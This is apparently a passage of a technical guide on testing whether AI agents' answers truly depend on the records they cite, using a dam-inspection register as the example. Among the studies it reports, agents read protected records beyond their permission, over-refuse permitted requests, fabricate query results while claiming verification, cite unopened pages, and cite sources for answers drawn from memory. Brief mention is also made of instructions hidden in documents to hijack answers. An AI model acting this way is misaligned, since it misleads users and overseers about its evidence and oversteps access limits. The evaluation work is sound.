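In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary. This shows that matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but not that the answer came from memory, because the model may have found it in the article about Ledger and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the altered summary does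 contain the planted words, so the model could have been literally following the instruction to answer from the passages.

There is some evidence that answering and citing are partly separate inside a model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss ran Llama 3.1 8B with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, then swapped parts of its internal state between the two runs. The model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing, such as Uganda. Its internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. The study used short questions about single facts, so the result may not hold for longer answers.

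### Removing a record

The simplest test of dependence is to take away D1 and see whether the agent still writes that Alder received a fair rating. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a version that can handle many sources at once:

1. Choose a random selection of the sources, leaving out about half.
2. Calculate how likely the model is to write the same claim from that selection.
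3. Repeat this at least 32 times with different selections.
4. Fit a formula that gives each source a score for its effect on the claim.

The formula is

log-odds of the claim ≈ baseline + sum of the scores of the sources present

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of writing C1 when D1 is present and a 30% chance without it. The log-odds are 2.2 and −0.8, so D1's score is about 3.0. The fitting method sets most scores to zero, since a claim usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, whereas removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98.

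A removal test can explain errors that a support check only detects. No record supports C3, but removing D1 would probably make C3 disappear, which would show that the agent had misread D1 rather than invented the repair. ContextCite also works well when a source has an obvious effect. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents to take over a model's answer, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

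Duplicates are harder to measure because removing one copy leaves the others. If the register has two copies of D1, removing either one appears to have no effect. ContextCite partly solves this because a quarter of its random selections omit both copies. Each copy then gets half of the original score, or about 1.5. But with five copies, each gets only a sixteenth of the original score, which the fitting method may round down to zero. The same problem occurs when different records each contain enough information to support the answer, such as D1 and an annual summary that repeats its rating.

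Removing all the copies together is better. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) compares the effects of hiding one copy of a fact and hiding every copy. Another option is to calculate *Shapley values*, which average a record's effect over every order in which the records could be added. Five identical copies would then each get a fifth of the credit. But *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that calculating these values is feasible only for small numbers of documents.

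If the agent already knows Alder's rating from training, it may still write C1 after D1 is removed, even if it originally read the rating from D1. So when an agent repeats a claim without the record, that doesn't prove it ignored the record the first time.

The number of model runs required also limits removal tests. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) gave a model ten documents per question, so removing them one at a time took about 11 runs per question. They therefore skipped this step in their evaluation of 7,405 questions and showed it only on a worked example. In that example, one cited document had little influence, while seven uncited ones appeared influential. However, they counted a document as influential if its score was at or above the median for that question, so about half the documents will usually qualify, however small their effects.

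To learn what the written answer depended on, the team should remove D1 from the retrieved records saved in the trace and rerun only the writing step. If D1 is removed from the register instead, the agent may search again and find a different record.

### Editing a record

An edit makes the agent choose between the record and its memory. A team can change Alder's rating in D1 from "fair" to "poor" and ask the question again:

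| Answer after the edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Alder received a poor rating | The claim depends on the record |
| Alder received a fair rating | The agent used its memory, found the old rating elsewhere, or rejected the edit |
| The register lists "poor", but this may be a mistake | The agent read the record and questioned it |
| No rating | Undecided |

The edit should also affect other claims. Birch would no longer be the only dam rated poor in the retrieved records, so an agent that updates C1 but repeats C5 has used only part of what it read.

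Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this test on six open models, using 800 questions and five Wikipedia passages per question. They picked a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a year, and replaced it throughout the passages. The share of claims that kept the original number was 1.2% for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, and 13.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest share, at 15.7%. Their test doesn't show whether the increase with size continues in today's much larger models.

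The four larger models still cited a source for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory. For example, one model gave 1977 as the year of *Smokey and the Bandit* but cited passages in which the date had been changed to 1952. In other cases, the models' answers did depend on the record, and they repeated edited information that was obviously false, such as an iPhone released in 1967.

The test result depends heavily on how the edit is made. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the passages' text but not their titles, so a model could still read the year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this reduced the measured rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. In the dam register, the old rating might also remain in a file name or in a later record's "previous rating" field.

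Larger edits also made the models keep the original date more often:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

If an edit introduces an impossible date, a model may read the record and correctly reject it, but the test would wrongly count its answer as coming from memory. Edits should therefore be small and plausible. Changing "fair" to "poor" works well for Alder because the inspector's note about seepage fits either rating.

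Some models report the edited value and add a warning. The 14-billion-parameter model did this in about a quarter of its cases, once suggesting that a 2029 date for the last season of *Jersey Shore* could be an error. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as dependent on the passages, but human annotators often disagreed. Leaving them out would raise that model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. These answers deserve their own category, because a user would want an agent to warn them about a suspicious record.

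Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify which claims came from the model's memory without editing anything further. They scored each method by how often it ranked a claim from memory as more suspicious than one from the passages, so guessing would score 50%. Removing one passage at a time scored 54% to 67%, depending on the model, and ContextCite scored 51% on the only model they tested it with. An entailment classifier averaged 51%.

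They conclude that support checks cannot detect answers from memory, because a model picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. This doesn't explain their result, though it is a good argument about ordinary records, where memory and record usually agree. The classifier read the edited passages, which no longer contained the remembered dates, so those claims were unsupported. For Qwen2.5 7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the date they stated, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims that followed the passages. A simple search for the date would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the classifier failed at checking dates.

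Asking the question without any records is an easier test, but it shows only what the model can answer from memory, not whether it relies on memory when it has the records. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original value without the passages for 220 claims, yet it followed the edited passages on 191 of them. Among the claims where it could not produce the original value, only 2.9% counted as coming from memory. Reliance on memory is therefore less of a concern for a private register that no model saw in training than for published guidelines or case law.

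### When dependence matters

A user who wants to know Alder's rating in May 2024 needs only an answer that the database supports. If the agent says the rating was fair and D1 lists it as fair, the claim is good, even if the agent remembered the rating and looked up D1 afterwards. The inspector's record is evidence about the dam regardless of how the agent wrote its sentence. Abbas and colleagues therefore seem wrong about single answers when they argue that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce.

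Whether an answer depends on the database matters when the records change. If a new inspection lowers Alder's rating to poor, an agent that relies on memory may go on reporting "fair" and citing the register. A support check would catch the error, but only if someone ran it on the new answer. An editing test can reveal the reliance on memory before the rating changes. Dependence also matters for a hospital whose guideline differs from standard practice, because its agent has to follow the hospital's guideline.

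Whether an answer depended on the source it cites also matters when the citation is given as the reason for a decision. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) examines legal answers in which a model may cite a real and accurate authority that had no effect on its verdict. A lawyer can still use that authority to check whether the verdict is right. But if an agency tells a dam's owner that it ordered repairs because of D1, and the agent would have recommended the repairs without D1, the agency has given the wrong reason.

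Most teams can check citation recall and precision routinely and run editing tests less often, such as before launch and whenever they change the model. Making the edits in a copy of the database keeps real users from seeing them. Even if the agent follows every edit in a test of a hundred records, it could still ignore up to about 3% of such changes.

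## Answers computed by database queries

Removing or editing a record is a good test when a claim depends on one or two records, but some answers depend on thousands. For instance, no single record in the dam register contains the number of dams with a poor rating, so an agent has to compute it. The agent writes a query in SQL, the usual language for querying tables. The database runs the query and returns rows, which may be records or figures calculated from them, and the model turns those rows into prose.

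Suppose a user asks which dams have a poor rating, and the agent writes this query:

```
SELECT dam FROM inspections
WHERE rating = 'Poor' AND year = 2024;
```

The database returns one row, Birch, and the agent writes claim C5: "Birch is the only dam in the register with a poor rating." But the agent's query was limited to 2024 inspections, which the user didn't ask for. Without that condition, the database would also have returned Cedar, which was inspected in 2023.

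### Four outcomes

Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026), in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, distinguish four outcomes that a single accuracy figure would merge:

1. The query runs.
2. It returns the right rows.
3. The written answer reports those rows accurately.
4. The whole system, including any filters and retries around the model, answers the question.

The query about poor ratings ran but returned the wrong rows. A verifier given only the row "Birch" could easily pass C5, but if it also had the query, it could see that the row covers only 2024. The trace should therefore include every query, and the verifier should read each query together with its rows.

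An answer can match the rows its query returned and still be wrong. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, describe a case from their own company's system, which answered questions about a government organisation's hazardous materials. A user asked how many pounds of water the organisation used per year. The system added up figures from storage reports and answered 329,949 pounds for 2024. Those reports record the weight of products that contain water, not the water in the products that staff handed out. After an expert defined "usage", a new query returned 2,619 pounds for the 2024 fiscal year. The two figures cover different periods and nobody has reconciled them, so the gap doesn't show the size of the error. Every number in the first answer matched a returned row, so the answer would have passed a check of faithfulness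 to the rows. Repeated runs also made the same choice.

Mistakes in queries are often small. *FALCON* lists invented filters as one type of mistake, such as adding `status = 'active'` when the question is about all employees. *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) studied an agent that answers questions about road crashes. Some of its queries had row limits that cut off trends, and some grouped AND/OR conditions wrongly, which changed which crashes were counted. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), AI labellers blamed a wrong filter for 129 of 288 faulty queries, far more than any other cause.

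Recent models still write queries that run but select the wrong data. In *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*, Lageweg, Goes and colleagues (2026) tested four models on Dutch government statistics, where codes stand for most categories. Even when given the right tables, GPT 6 selected exactly the right data for only 70% of the questions, although just 1% of its queries for English questions failed to run. All four models chose the wrong categories on 45 of the 307 English questions, so asking a second model to write the query may not reveal the error.

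Strict scoring can also make models look worse than they are. GPT 6 scored 10% on matching the expected English results, partly because a correct value scores zero if the result's columns differ from the expected ones. For example, GPT 6 returned the right number when asked how much electricity one sector in Amstelveen received in 2010, but it failed because the expected result also had columns for region, period and sector.

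### The Chicago crime study

Rao and colleagues tested two agents on a copy of Chicago's public crime records, with 8,643,493 incidents from 2001 to September 2026. Both agents used the open model gpt-oss-120b. The simple agent writes a query, runs it and summarises the result. The full agent adds a relevance filter, which rejects questions that don't seem to concern the database, and a validator, which checks whether a query can run and gives the model up to two more attempts if it can't.

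Each agent answered the same 96 questions five times with each of four prompts, making 40 runs and 3,840 responses in all. In the table, "rows match" means that a program found the agent's rows equal to those of a reference query after rounding numbers to two decimals and ignoring row order, column names and letter case. The last column also counts results that an LLM judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, rated as equivalent.

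| Agent | Prompt | Query runs | Rows match | Rows match, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | One sentence | 67.1% | 52.9% | 62.1% |
| Simple | Ten rules | 99.0% | 77.3% | 93.1% |
| Simple | Rules, one example | 98.5% | 79.0% | 91.9% |
| Simple | Rules, four examples | 97.9% | 83.5% | 91.5% |
| Full | One sentence | 91.7% | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Full | Ten rules | 91.7% | 71.9% | 86.2% |
| Full | Rules, one example | 91.7% | 73.3% | 86.7% |
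| Full | Rules, four examples | 91.7% | 78.3% | 87.5% |

With the one-sentence prompt, a third of the simple agent's queries failed, mostly because the model left out the quotation marks that this database requires around upper-case column names. Either the rules or the validator alone was enough to fix this. All 160 queries that failed the validator's first check ran after a retry.

Once the prompt had rules, the full agent answered fewer questions correctly than the simple one, even though its validator worked perfectly by its own measure. This was because the agent's filter rejected the same eight legitimate questions in every run. One was "Which year had the highest number of homicide offenses?" The filter looked for keywords such as "most" and "top", and "highest" wasn't on the list.

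Neither the rules nor the validator eliminated wrong results. In every configuration, about four to six questions per run got a query that ran but returned the wrong rows. A validator that checks only whether a query can run cannot catch these errors.

The judge raised overall measured accuracy from 73.5% to 85.5% by accepting 459 of the 676 results that ran but did not match, for reasons such as weekday names in place of numbers. Nobody audited its decisions. Even if every exact match was correct, true accuracy could be anywhere from 73.5%, if the judge should have accepted none of the 676, to 91.1%, if it should have accepted all of them. The decisions involved only 148 distinct pairs of agent and reference queries, so a person could check them all.

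The judge also received at most the first 20 rows and 700 characters of each result, without the total row count. Reference results had up to 77 rows, so the judge could not have distinguished two lists that differed only after row 20.

An incorrect query can still return an answer that matches exactly. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one query counted medical examinations and another counted patients, yet both returned 2 on the test database. When the researchers searched for databases on which such pairs of queries return different results, the measured accuracy of ten systems fell by 11.3% to 14.2%.

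Reference queries are sometimes wrong. Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, part of a widely used benchmark. One reference query counted kindergarten pupils, although the question was about grades 1 to 12. After they corrected a sample of 100 questions, one of sixteen systems rose from seventh place to first. A team that writes its own reference queries should have a second person check them.

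### Numbers that changed in the written answer

In the Chicago study, the judge also scored each written answer from 1 to 5:

| Score | Written answer |
|---|---|
| 5 | Fully faithful to the rows, answers the question directly, omits nothing important |
| 4 | Faithful, with a minor flaw such as a slight omission or loose rounding |
| 3 | Answers only part of the question, is vague, or has a misreading that doesn't reverse the answer |
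| 2 | Misstates the results, draws a conclusion the rows don't support, or answers a different question |
| 1 | Invents numbers, contradicts the rows, or reports no results when data exist |

The judge compared each answer with the rows from the agent's own query, not the reference rows, so an accurate summary of the wrong rows could score 5. The score also covers omissions and relevance, so it doesn't measure faithfulness alone. If no query ran for a question, the answer automatically scored 1. With four examples, the full agent averaged 4.05, including eight automatic 1s per run. Its other answers averaged about 4.3.

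The simple agent's averages were much lower, between 2.3 and 2.9. Both agents used the same component to write their answers, so this gap does not show that the filter and validator improved the writing. The component often miscopied numbers. For example, one query returned 2,158,897 arrests, and the answer gave 2,158,806. Rao and colleagues examined 849 answers to questions whose result was a single whole number of at least 1,000. Only 399 (47%) repeated it exactly.

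The errors depended on when the runs took place. All the simple agent's runs came first. In those runs and the full agent's first seven, 110 of 560 answers (20%) had the exact number. From the full agent's eighth run onward, all 289 answers did. The change came partway through the five runs with the rules-only prompt. The average score rose from 2.75 in the first two of these runs to 4.03 in the last three, although the agent, prompt and code stayed the same.

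The full agent's later runs therefore differed from the simple agent's in timing as well as design, so the scores can't show which agent writes better answers. Rao and colleagues suggest that the company hosting the model may have changed how it ran the model, but they couldn't confirm this. They also couldn't rule out that such a change affected the queries, though the accuracy of the results hardly varied across those five runs. Alternating between the two agents would have exposed both to any such change.

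The component that wrote the answers received only the first ten rows of each result. If 30 wards met a condition, it might write that ten did. The judge received at most twenty rows and no total, so it could detect some of the missing wards but couldn't determine that there were 30.

Giving the model the row count along with the rows would help, with almost no extra work. In *DataSTORM* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a research agent for large databases, the software also computes each column's most common values and, for numeric columns, the minimum, maximum, median and mean. The model receives these figures even when the table is too long to show in full.

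### Invented query results

A model can also write a query and then make up the result before the database runs it. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Text-to-SQL*, found this in conversations between language models and a simulated user, covering 1,072 tasks on 13 databases. In one conversation, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a query to find a bowler's ID, immediately gave the ID as 14, and told the user it had verified their identity. The actual ID was 8.

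To detect such cases, Sun and colleagues searched the model's own text for a query followed immediately by the marker that normally introduces the database's output. The rate was 44.3% for DeepSeek-V3, 26.2% for OmniSQL-32B, about 10% for several others and 0.09% for GPT-4o. Sun and colleagues suspect that some models learned to write out intermediate results while training on step-by-step problems. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

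If the model invents a query result, a verifier that reads only the conversation can miss it, because the answer may match the made-up rows perfectly. The verifier should therefore take the rows from the database's log. The software can also prevent invented results by stopping the model as soon as it finishes writing a query and letting it continue only after the real result arrives.

### Recomputing numbers

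A program can check most numbers in an answer without an LLM judge. Venkat and Anjali look for each number among the values the query returned, allowing for rounding to the number of decimals in the answer. They also accept a number that matches the row count or, for percentages, a returned value multiplied by 100. When they changed one number in each of 60 correct answers to a value that wasn't in the returned rows, the check caught all 60. A similar check would have caught the altered arrest total in the Chicago study.

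The check ignores whole numbers from 1 to 5, and *VERITYGATE* (2026) always allows 0 to 3. This avoids false alarms over phrases like "two reasons". But a count of dams in poor condition may well be small, so a checker for the register should exempt only numbers that don't count records.

A number in an answer can also match the query result but describe the wrong record. "Alder received a fair rating in 2021" passes if the query returned both D1 and D2, because 2021 appears in D2. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) studied numbers with the wrong source in papers written by AI research agents. Of 53 claims that people could not trace to the evidence, an LLM verifier accepted 19 (36%) and a strict program accepted 7 (13%). The program also failed to certify many correct claims, so a person should review what it rejects. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) uses a stronger rule, which marks a number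 as verified only if it is linked to a particular source value and passes a fixed check. For the register, that means linking each year to its inspection.

Checking a percentage, total or difference requires recalculating it from the records, and a percentage also needs the right denominator. The register has four records but only three dams, so `COUNT(*)` returns 4 and `COUNT(DISTINCT dam)` returns 3. Two of the three dams (67%) have a poor latest rating, but dividing by the number of records would give 50%.

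If an answer compares results from several queries, the queries also need the same conditions. Liu, Jiang and colleagues describe separate searches of a conflict database that counted "protesters" differently, because some included groups listed as associated with an event and others didn't. Each number could match its own query result even though the comparison was wrong.

### "Only", "most" and other claims about the whole table

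To test C5, the verifier needs a query over the whole register. This one finds every dam whose latest inspection gave it a poor rating:

```
SELECT dam, inspected, rating
FROM inspections AS i
WHERE rating = 'Poor'
  AND inspected = (SELECT MAX(inspected)
                   FROM inspections
                   WHERE dam = i.dam);
```

The query returns Birch and Cedar, so C5 is false. The claim would be supported only if the query returned just Birch. The date condition excludes dams that once had a poor rating but now have a better one.

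The verifier should write this query from the claim and the user's question, without seeing the agent's query, because otherwise it might copy the unwanted 2024 filter. For questions that users ask often, an engineer can write the query once and the verifier can reuse it. (Claims that the database contains no matching record also require checking what the agent searched.)

Claims with "most", "highest" or "worst" need a check for ties. If Birch and Cedar tie for the worst rating, a query that sorts the dams by rating and keeps one row may return either, and the agent will call that dam the worst. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* lists ties among the typical cases in which two queries disagree but both are faithful to the question. The verifier should retrieve every tied dam, and the answer should mention the tie.

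Order also matters when the user asks for a ranking. The Chicago comparison ignored row order, so a list of the most common crimes could have counted as an exact match even with the crimes in the wrong order. A verifier should compare ranked lists position by position, while allowing tied items to swap places.

### Missing values, units and dates

A correct query can still give a misleading answer if values are missing. If a fourth dam had no rating, a search for poor ratings and a search for ratings other than poor would both leave it out without warning. The answer should therefore include the number of dams without a rating.

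Venkat and Anjali describe an illustrative case where a query finds 2 sites in a state instead of the true 213, because staff stopped filling in the location column years ago. They also check for placeholder codes such as −1 or 9999, which a query might otherwise add to a total as if they were real measurements.

Filling in missing values can also cause errors. In the Chicago database, "OTHER OFFENSE" replaced missing crime types, and the most frequent date in the same year replaced missing dates. An answer about the busiest day of a year could therefore count incidents that happened on other days. The accuracy scores can't show this error because the agent's query and the reference query use the same altered data. Keeping a column that marks filled-in values would let a verifier repeat the count without them.

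Units and definitions need checking before the agent adds or compares numbers. The software in Lageweg and colleagues' benchmark rejects queries that add percentages from different measures, or a weight to an amount of money. Two figures can have the same name or unit and still not be comparable. In the Dutch statistics, "green energy" includes biomass in some tables but not others, and the method for calculating electricity prices in the consumer price index changed in 2023. A comparison of prices from before and after that change needs a note explaining it, even if every number is correct.

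The answer should also give the date of the data. Chicago's production database updates weekly, but the copy used in the study stops at 29 September 2026, so a count of thefts "this year" from that copy leaves out any after that date. To verify an old answer, the team needs to run the query on the data as they stood when the agent answered, because records added or corrected since then can make a correct answer look wrong.

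## Checking what the agent searched

A complete trace of the agent's searches and the records it opened shows how it reached its answer. When an agent chooses its own searches, the trace shows whether it answered correctly without opening the record that contains the answer, opened a record the user has no right to see, or relied on one written after the date in question. Rerunning a query shows only whether a number is right, and a citation check shows only whether the cited record supports the claim.

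On public benchmarks, agents can often answer correctly without searching. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) gave a DeepSeek model 3,869 test questions and no documents, and the model's answer exactly matched the expected one for 36.65% of them. An agent built on that model could score well even if its searches were useless.

Agents can also cite pages they never opened. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that two deep research agents, which run many web searches and write long reports, made up 10.7% of the web addresses they cited. For eight simpler models with web search, the rate was 4.8%. But OpenAI's agent, one of the two, made up only 3.5%, possibly because it cites only pages it has visited. With a database, a program can easily enforce that rule by checking that each cited record appears in the trace.

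### Scoring the search as well as the answer

A framework released in June 2026 scores both the answer and the search, without an LLM judge:

1. Software logs the agent's searches, the records it fetches and its final answer.
2. From these logs, the software drafts a contract, which sets out what the agent has to check and what evidence it may use, given who is asking and the date in question.
3. A program flags unusable drafts, such as a question about a missing document with no list of places to look. A person then reviews and completes the contract.
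4. The answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for matching the known answer, and the trace gets one for meeting the contract.
5. The final score is a weighted average of the two, reduced if the agent broke any rules.

The weights depend on the kind of question:

| Question | Answer | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Could this person have known about something at the time? | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Would one event have happened without another? | 0.50 | 0.50 |
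| Does something exist, or is it missing? | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The full formula is

score = (answer weight × answer score + trace weight × trace score) × (1 − v)²

where v is the rate of violations across the agent's tool calls. If a quarter of the calls break a rule, the agent keeps 56% of its score. If half do, it keeps 25%.

Suppose a user asks whether any dam other than Birch has a poor rating, and the contract requires the latest inspection of each dam (D1, D3 and D4). The agent opens D1 and D3, misses D4, and wrongly answers no. If the trace score is the share of required records that the agent opened, the final score is 0.70 × 2/3, or 0.47. An agent that opened nothing and correctly guessed yes would score only 0.30. That ranking makes sense for comparing how well agents search, but it would mislead anyone who used the score to judge how often to trust the answers. It is better to publish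 the trace and answer scores separately.

### Three case studies

The framework was tested on a simulated company with 72 people and nine systems, including email, chat and a wiki. One question was whether a wiki page involving an employee called Jamie dated from 2 March 2026. The agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered that no such page existed. The page did exist and was one of the eleven records the contract listed, but the agent never opened it. Two LLM judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, still scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85, and Kimi praised the agent for checking all of that day's wiki activity.

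This is good evidence against letting a judge grade an answer from its prose, but weaker evidence for scoring traces, because the judges saw neither the records nor the correct answer. Comparing the agent's answer with the correct one was enough to catch the error, and the answer score was zero.

The other two case studies have the same weakness. In one, the agent opened meeting transcripts that human resources staff could not access, then wrongly concluded that an employee in that department could have known what was in them. In the other, it opened an incident ticket but not the chat thread listed in it, and so missed the link between the incident and a later exchange with an outside contact. Both answers were wrong, with scores of 0 and 0.06. None of the three cases shows the agent reaching a right answer through faulty steps, the failure that only a trace can reveal.

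The penalty also seems to be missing from one published score. The human resources case had seven violations, but its score after the penalty is 0.230, the same as its weighted score before any penalty (0.60 × 0.384).

The full test had 96 questions, all answered by the same model:

| Question | Number | Answer score, no search | Answer score, with search | Trace score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What someone could have known | 30 | 0.200 | 0.214 | 0.637 |
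| Cause and effect | 27 | 0.220 | 0.063 | 0.357 |
| Whether something exists | 39 | 0.487 | 0.359 | 0.421 |

Searching hardly helped with the first kind of question, and answers to the other two kinds were worse when the agent searched. One possible reason is that an agent that searches briefly and finds nothing becomes too confident that there is nothing to find. These results come from one model, one simulated company and one author, so they can't show how common such failures are elsewhere.

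### Claiming that something does not exist

Like C5, "No other dam has a poor rating" is a claim about the whole register. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026), which studies agents in a simulated household, allows an agent to say that an object is not in a place only if the agent inspected the place, it received a complete list of what was there, and the object was not on the list. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, add that the list must cover everything the question asks about.

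| What the agent's search returns | "Birch is the only dam with a poor rating" |
|---|---|
| The first match, Birch | Undecided |
| The 20 closest matches, in which only Birch has a poor rating | Undecided |
| All inspections from 2024, in which only Birch has a poor rating | Undecided |
| Birch, and a count of two dams with a poor rating | False |
| The latest rating of every dam, with only Birch's poor | True |

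An agent can confirm that a table has no matching record by querying the whole register. Confirming that a document doesn't exist is harder. To say that nobody wrote a report after a dam failure, the agent has to look everywhere such a report might be, and someone has to know where those places are. The list of those places is the most useful part of a contract.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues tested whether models can tell a complete list from an incomplete one. They wrote pairs of examples with the same question and listed facts, changing only how much the list covered. None of the lists contained the item in question, so the right answer was "no" if the list covered the whole question and "unknown" otherwise. When the right answer was "unknown", Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" 37.2% of the time with a plain prompt and 26.9% of the time when the prompt explained the rule. Explaining the rule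 lowered the rate from 40.8% to 13.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 76.0% to 44.6% for Gemma-4-12B.

The models did worst when only the type of source showed that a list was incomplete. Even with various prompts, they recognised at most 28% of these lists as incomplete. This matters because search results often come without a warning that there are more results. All three models are fairly small, so stronger ones may do better.

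When the prompt favoured "unknown" in doubtful cases, Qwen's unjustified "no" answers fell to 13.0%, but it also failed to say "no" in 30.6% of the cases where the list was complete. A test of absence therefore needs questions with complete lists as well as incomplete ones, or an agent that always answers "unknown" will get full marks.

How the search tool presents its results can matter as much as the model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, asked agents to do things like cancel a flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two reservations matched her name. They measured how often the agent went ahead without asking which one the user meant:

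| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents, average | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| First match only | 79% | 93% to 100% |
| First match, with a note that there may be more | 79% | 3% to 14% |
| First match, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) handled the count perfectly, but they were misled as easily as the others when nothing hinted at a second reservation. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can do better if its searches return the same thing whether there is one match or two. The models were asked to act rather than to answer questions, but the proof also applies to an agent that has to say whether Birch is the only dam with a poor rating. This is another reason for a search tool to return the total number of matches along with the results.

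The trace check also has to look at what the tool returned, not just whether the agent called the right one. The agent that wrongly told Gupta and colleagues that a task didn't exist had called the right tool, so a contract that only required the call would have passed its search. Checking the returned result would also show whether the lookup failed or the agent misread the result.

### Permission limits

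Agents can often open more records than the person they are working for can. Suppose the dam register has confidential draft reports that only engineers may read. A member of the public asks for one, and the agent correctly refuses because of the restriction, but only after it has opened and read the report.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests for this with 100 pairs of office tasks. In almost every pair, the two requests are identical, but a record somewhere in the company's systems makes one permitted and the other forbidden. An agent passes only if it completes the permitted task and does no harm in the forbidden one. A program scores the agent from the log and the final state of the systems, without an LLM judge.

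The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of the pairs. In the forbidden versions, 78.3% of violations were reads of protected records before the agent had established that it was allowed to read them. Only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had gathered enough evidence. Checking only final decisions would therefore have missed most of the violations. But Zhao and Lin used trial runs to make these tasks harder, so the figures don't show how often agents break such rules in ordinary work.

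The two Gemini 4 configurations read protected records too early in about a third of the forbidden tasks. The two GPT 6.2 configurations rarely did, but they refused between 31.8% and 45.2% of the permitted requests. Counting only violations would favour the GPT configurations because it would leave out these refusals of legitimate work.

Telling the agent which checks to make is a simple remedy. Zhao and Lin did this with four models on 12 separate tasks with protected records, without revealing the results of the checks. The models had passed between 30.6% and 86.1% of pairs without this help, and passed at least 97.2% with it. A team that has written a contract can put its required checks in the agent's instructions, and should test the agent with and without them. It is still safer for the database to block forbidden reads.

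### Time limits

Suppose an insurer asks what the register showed about Alder in January 2024. The right answer is "satisfactory", from D2, because the inspection that lowered the rating to "fair" was not until May. An agent that answers "fair" and cites D1 passes a support check, but its evidence dates from after January.

Filtering records by date may not keep out later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, collected nearly 400 forecasting questions with known outcomes and searched for pages from before each question opened. Google's date filter let through at least one page with major information from after that date for 71% of the questions, and at least one that gave away the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

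Some pages had an old publication date but newer content. For example, a database of missile tests first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023. Other pages had old articles beside links to recent news, or displayed the wrong date. Even a missing event could reveal an answer. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which showed that there hadn't been one by 2024.

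These leaks made a forecasting model look much better than it was. El Lahib and colleagues measured its error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions, the model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks.

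A dam register has the same problem if staff overwrite old entries, even though it has no news links. If a clerk corrected D2 in 2025, the record would still show its 2021 inspection date. As with old query results, the test must use the data as they stood on the date in question, from a saved copy or a history of every change.

### Opening a record and then ignoring it

The trace can show that the agent opened a record, but not that it used the record in its answer. Editing the record and rerunning the agent to see whether the answer changes tests this directly. Comparing what the agent writes between searches with what it has just retrieved takes less work but is a weaker check.

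*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) did this for search agents trained with rewards for correct final answers. After each search, these agents write a passage of reasoning before they search again or answer. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked a passage as unfaithful if it ignored or contradicted the retrieved text or added something unsupported. The table shows results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

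| Agent (7 billion parameters) | Correct answers | Faithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 58.6% |
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 56.4% |
| Search-R1, also rewarded for correct format | 43.6% | 23.6% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 16.0% |

The agents were almost equally accurate, but the share of faithful reasoning ranged from 16% to 59%, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether an agent's reasoning follows what it retrieved. An agent can also score low on faithfulness without misreading anything. The version of Search-R1 with the format reward often went straight to its next search without discussing the documents. It may still have used them, because a model's written reasoning isn't a complete record of how it reached an answer.

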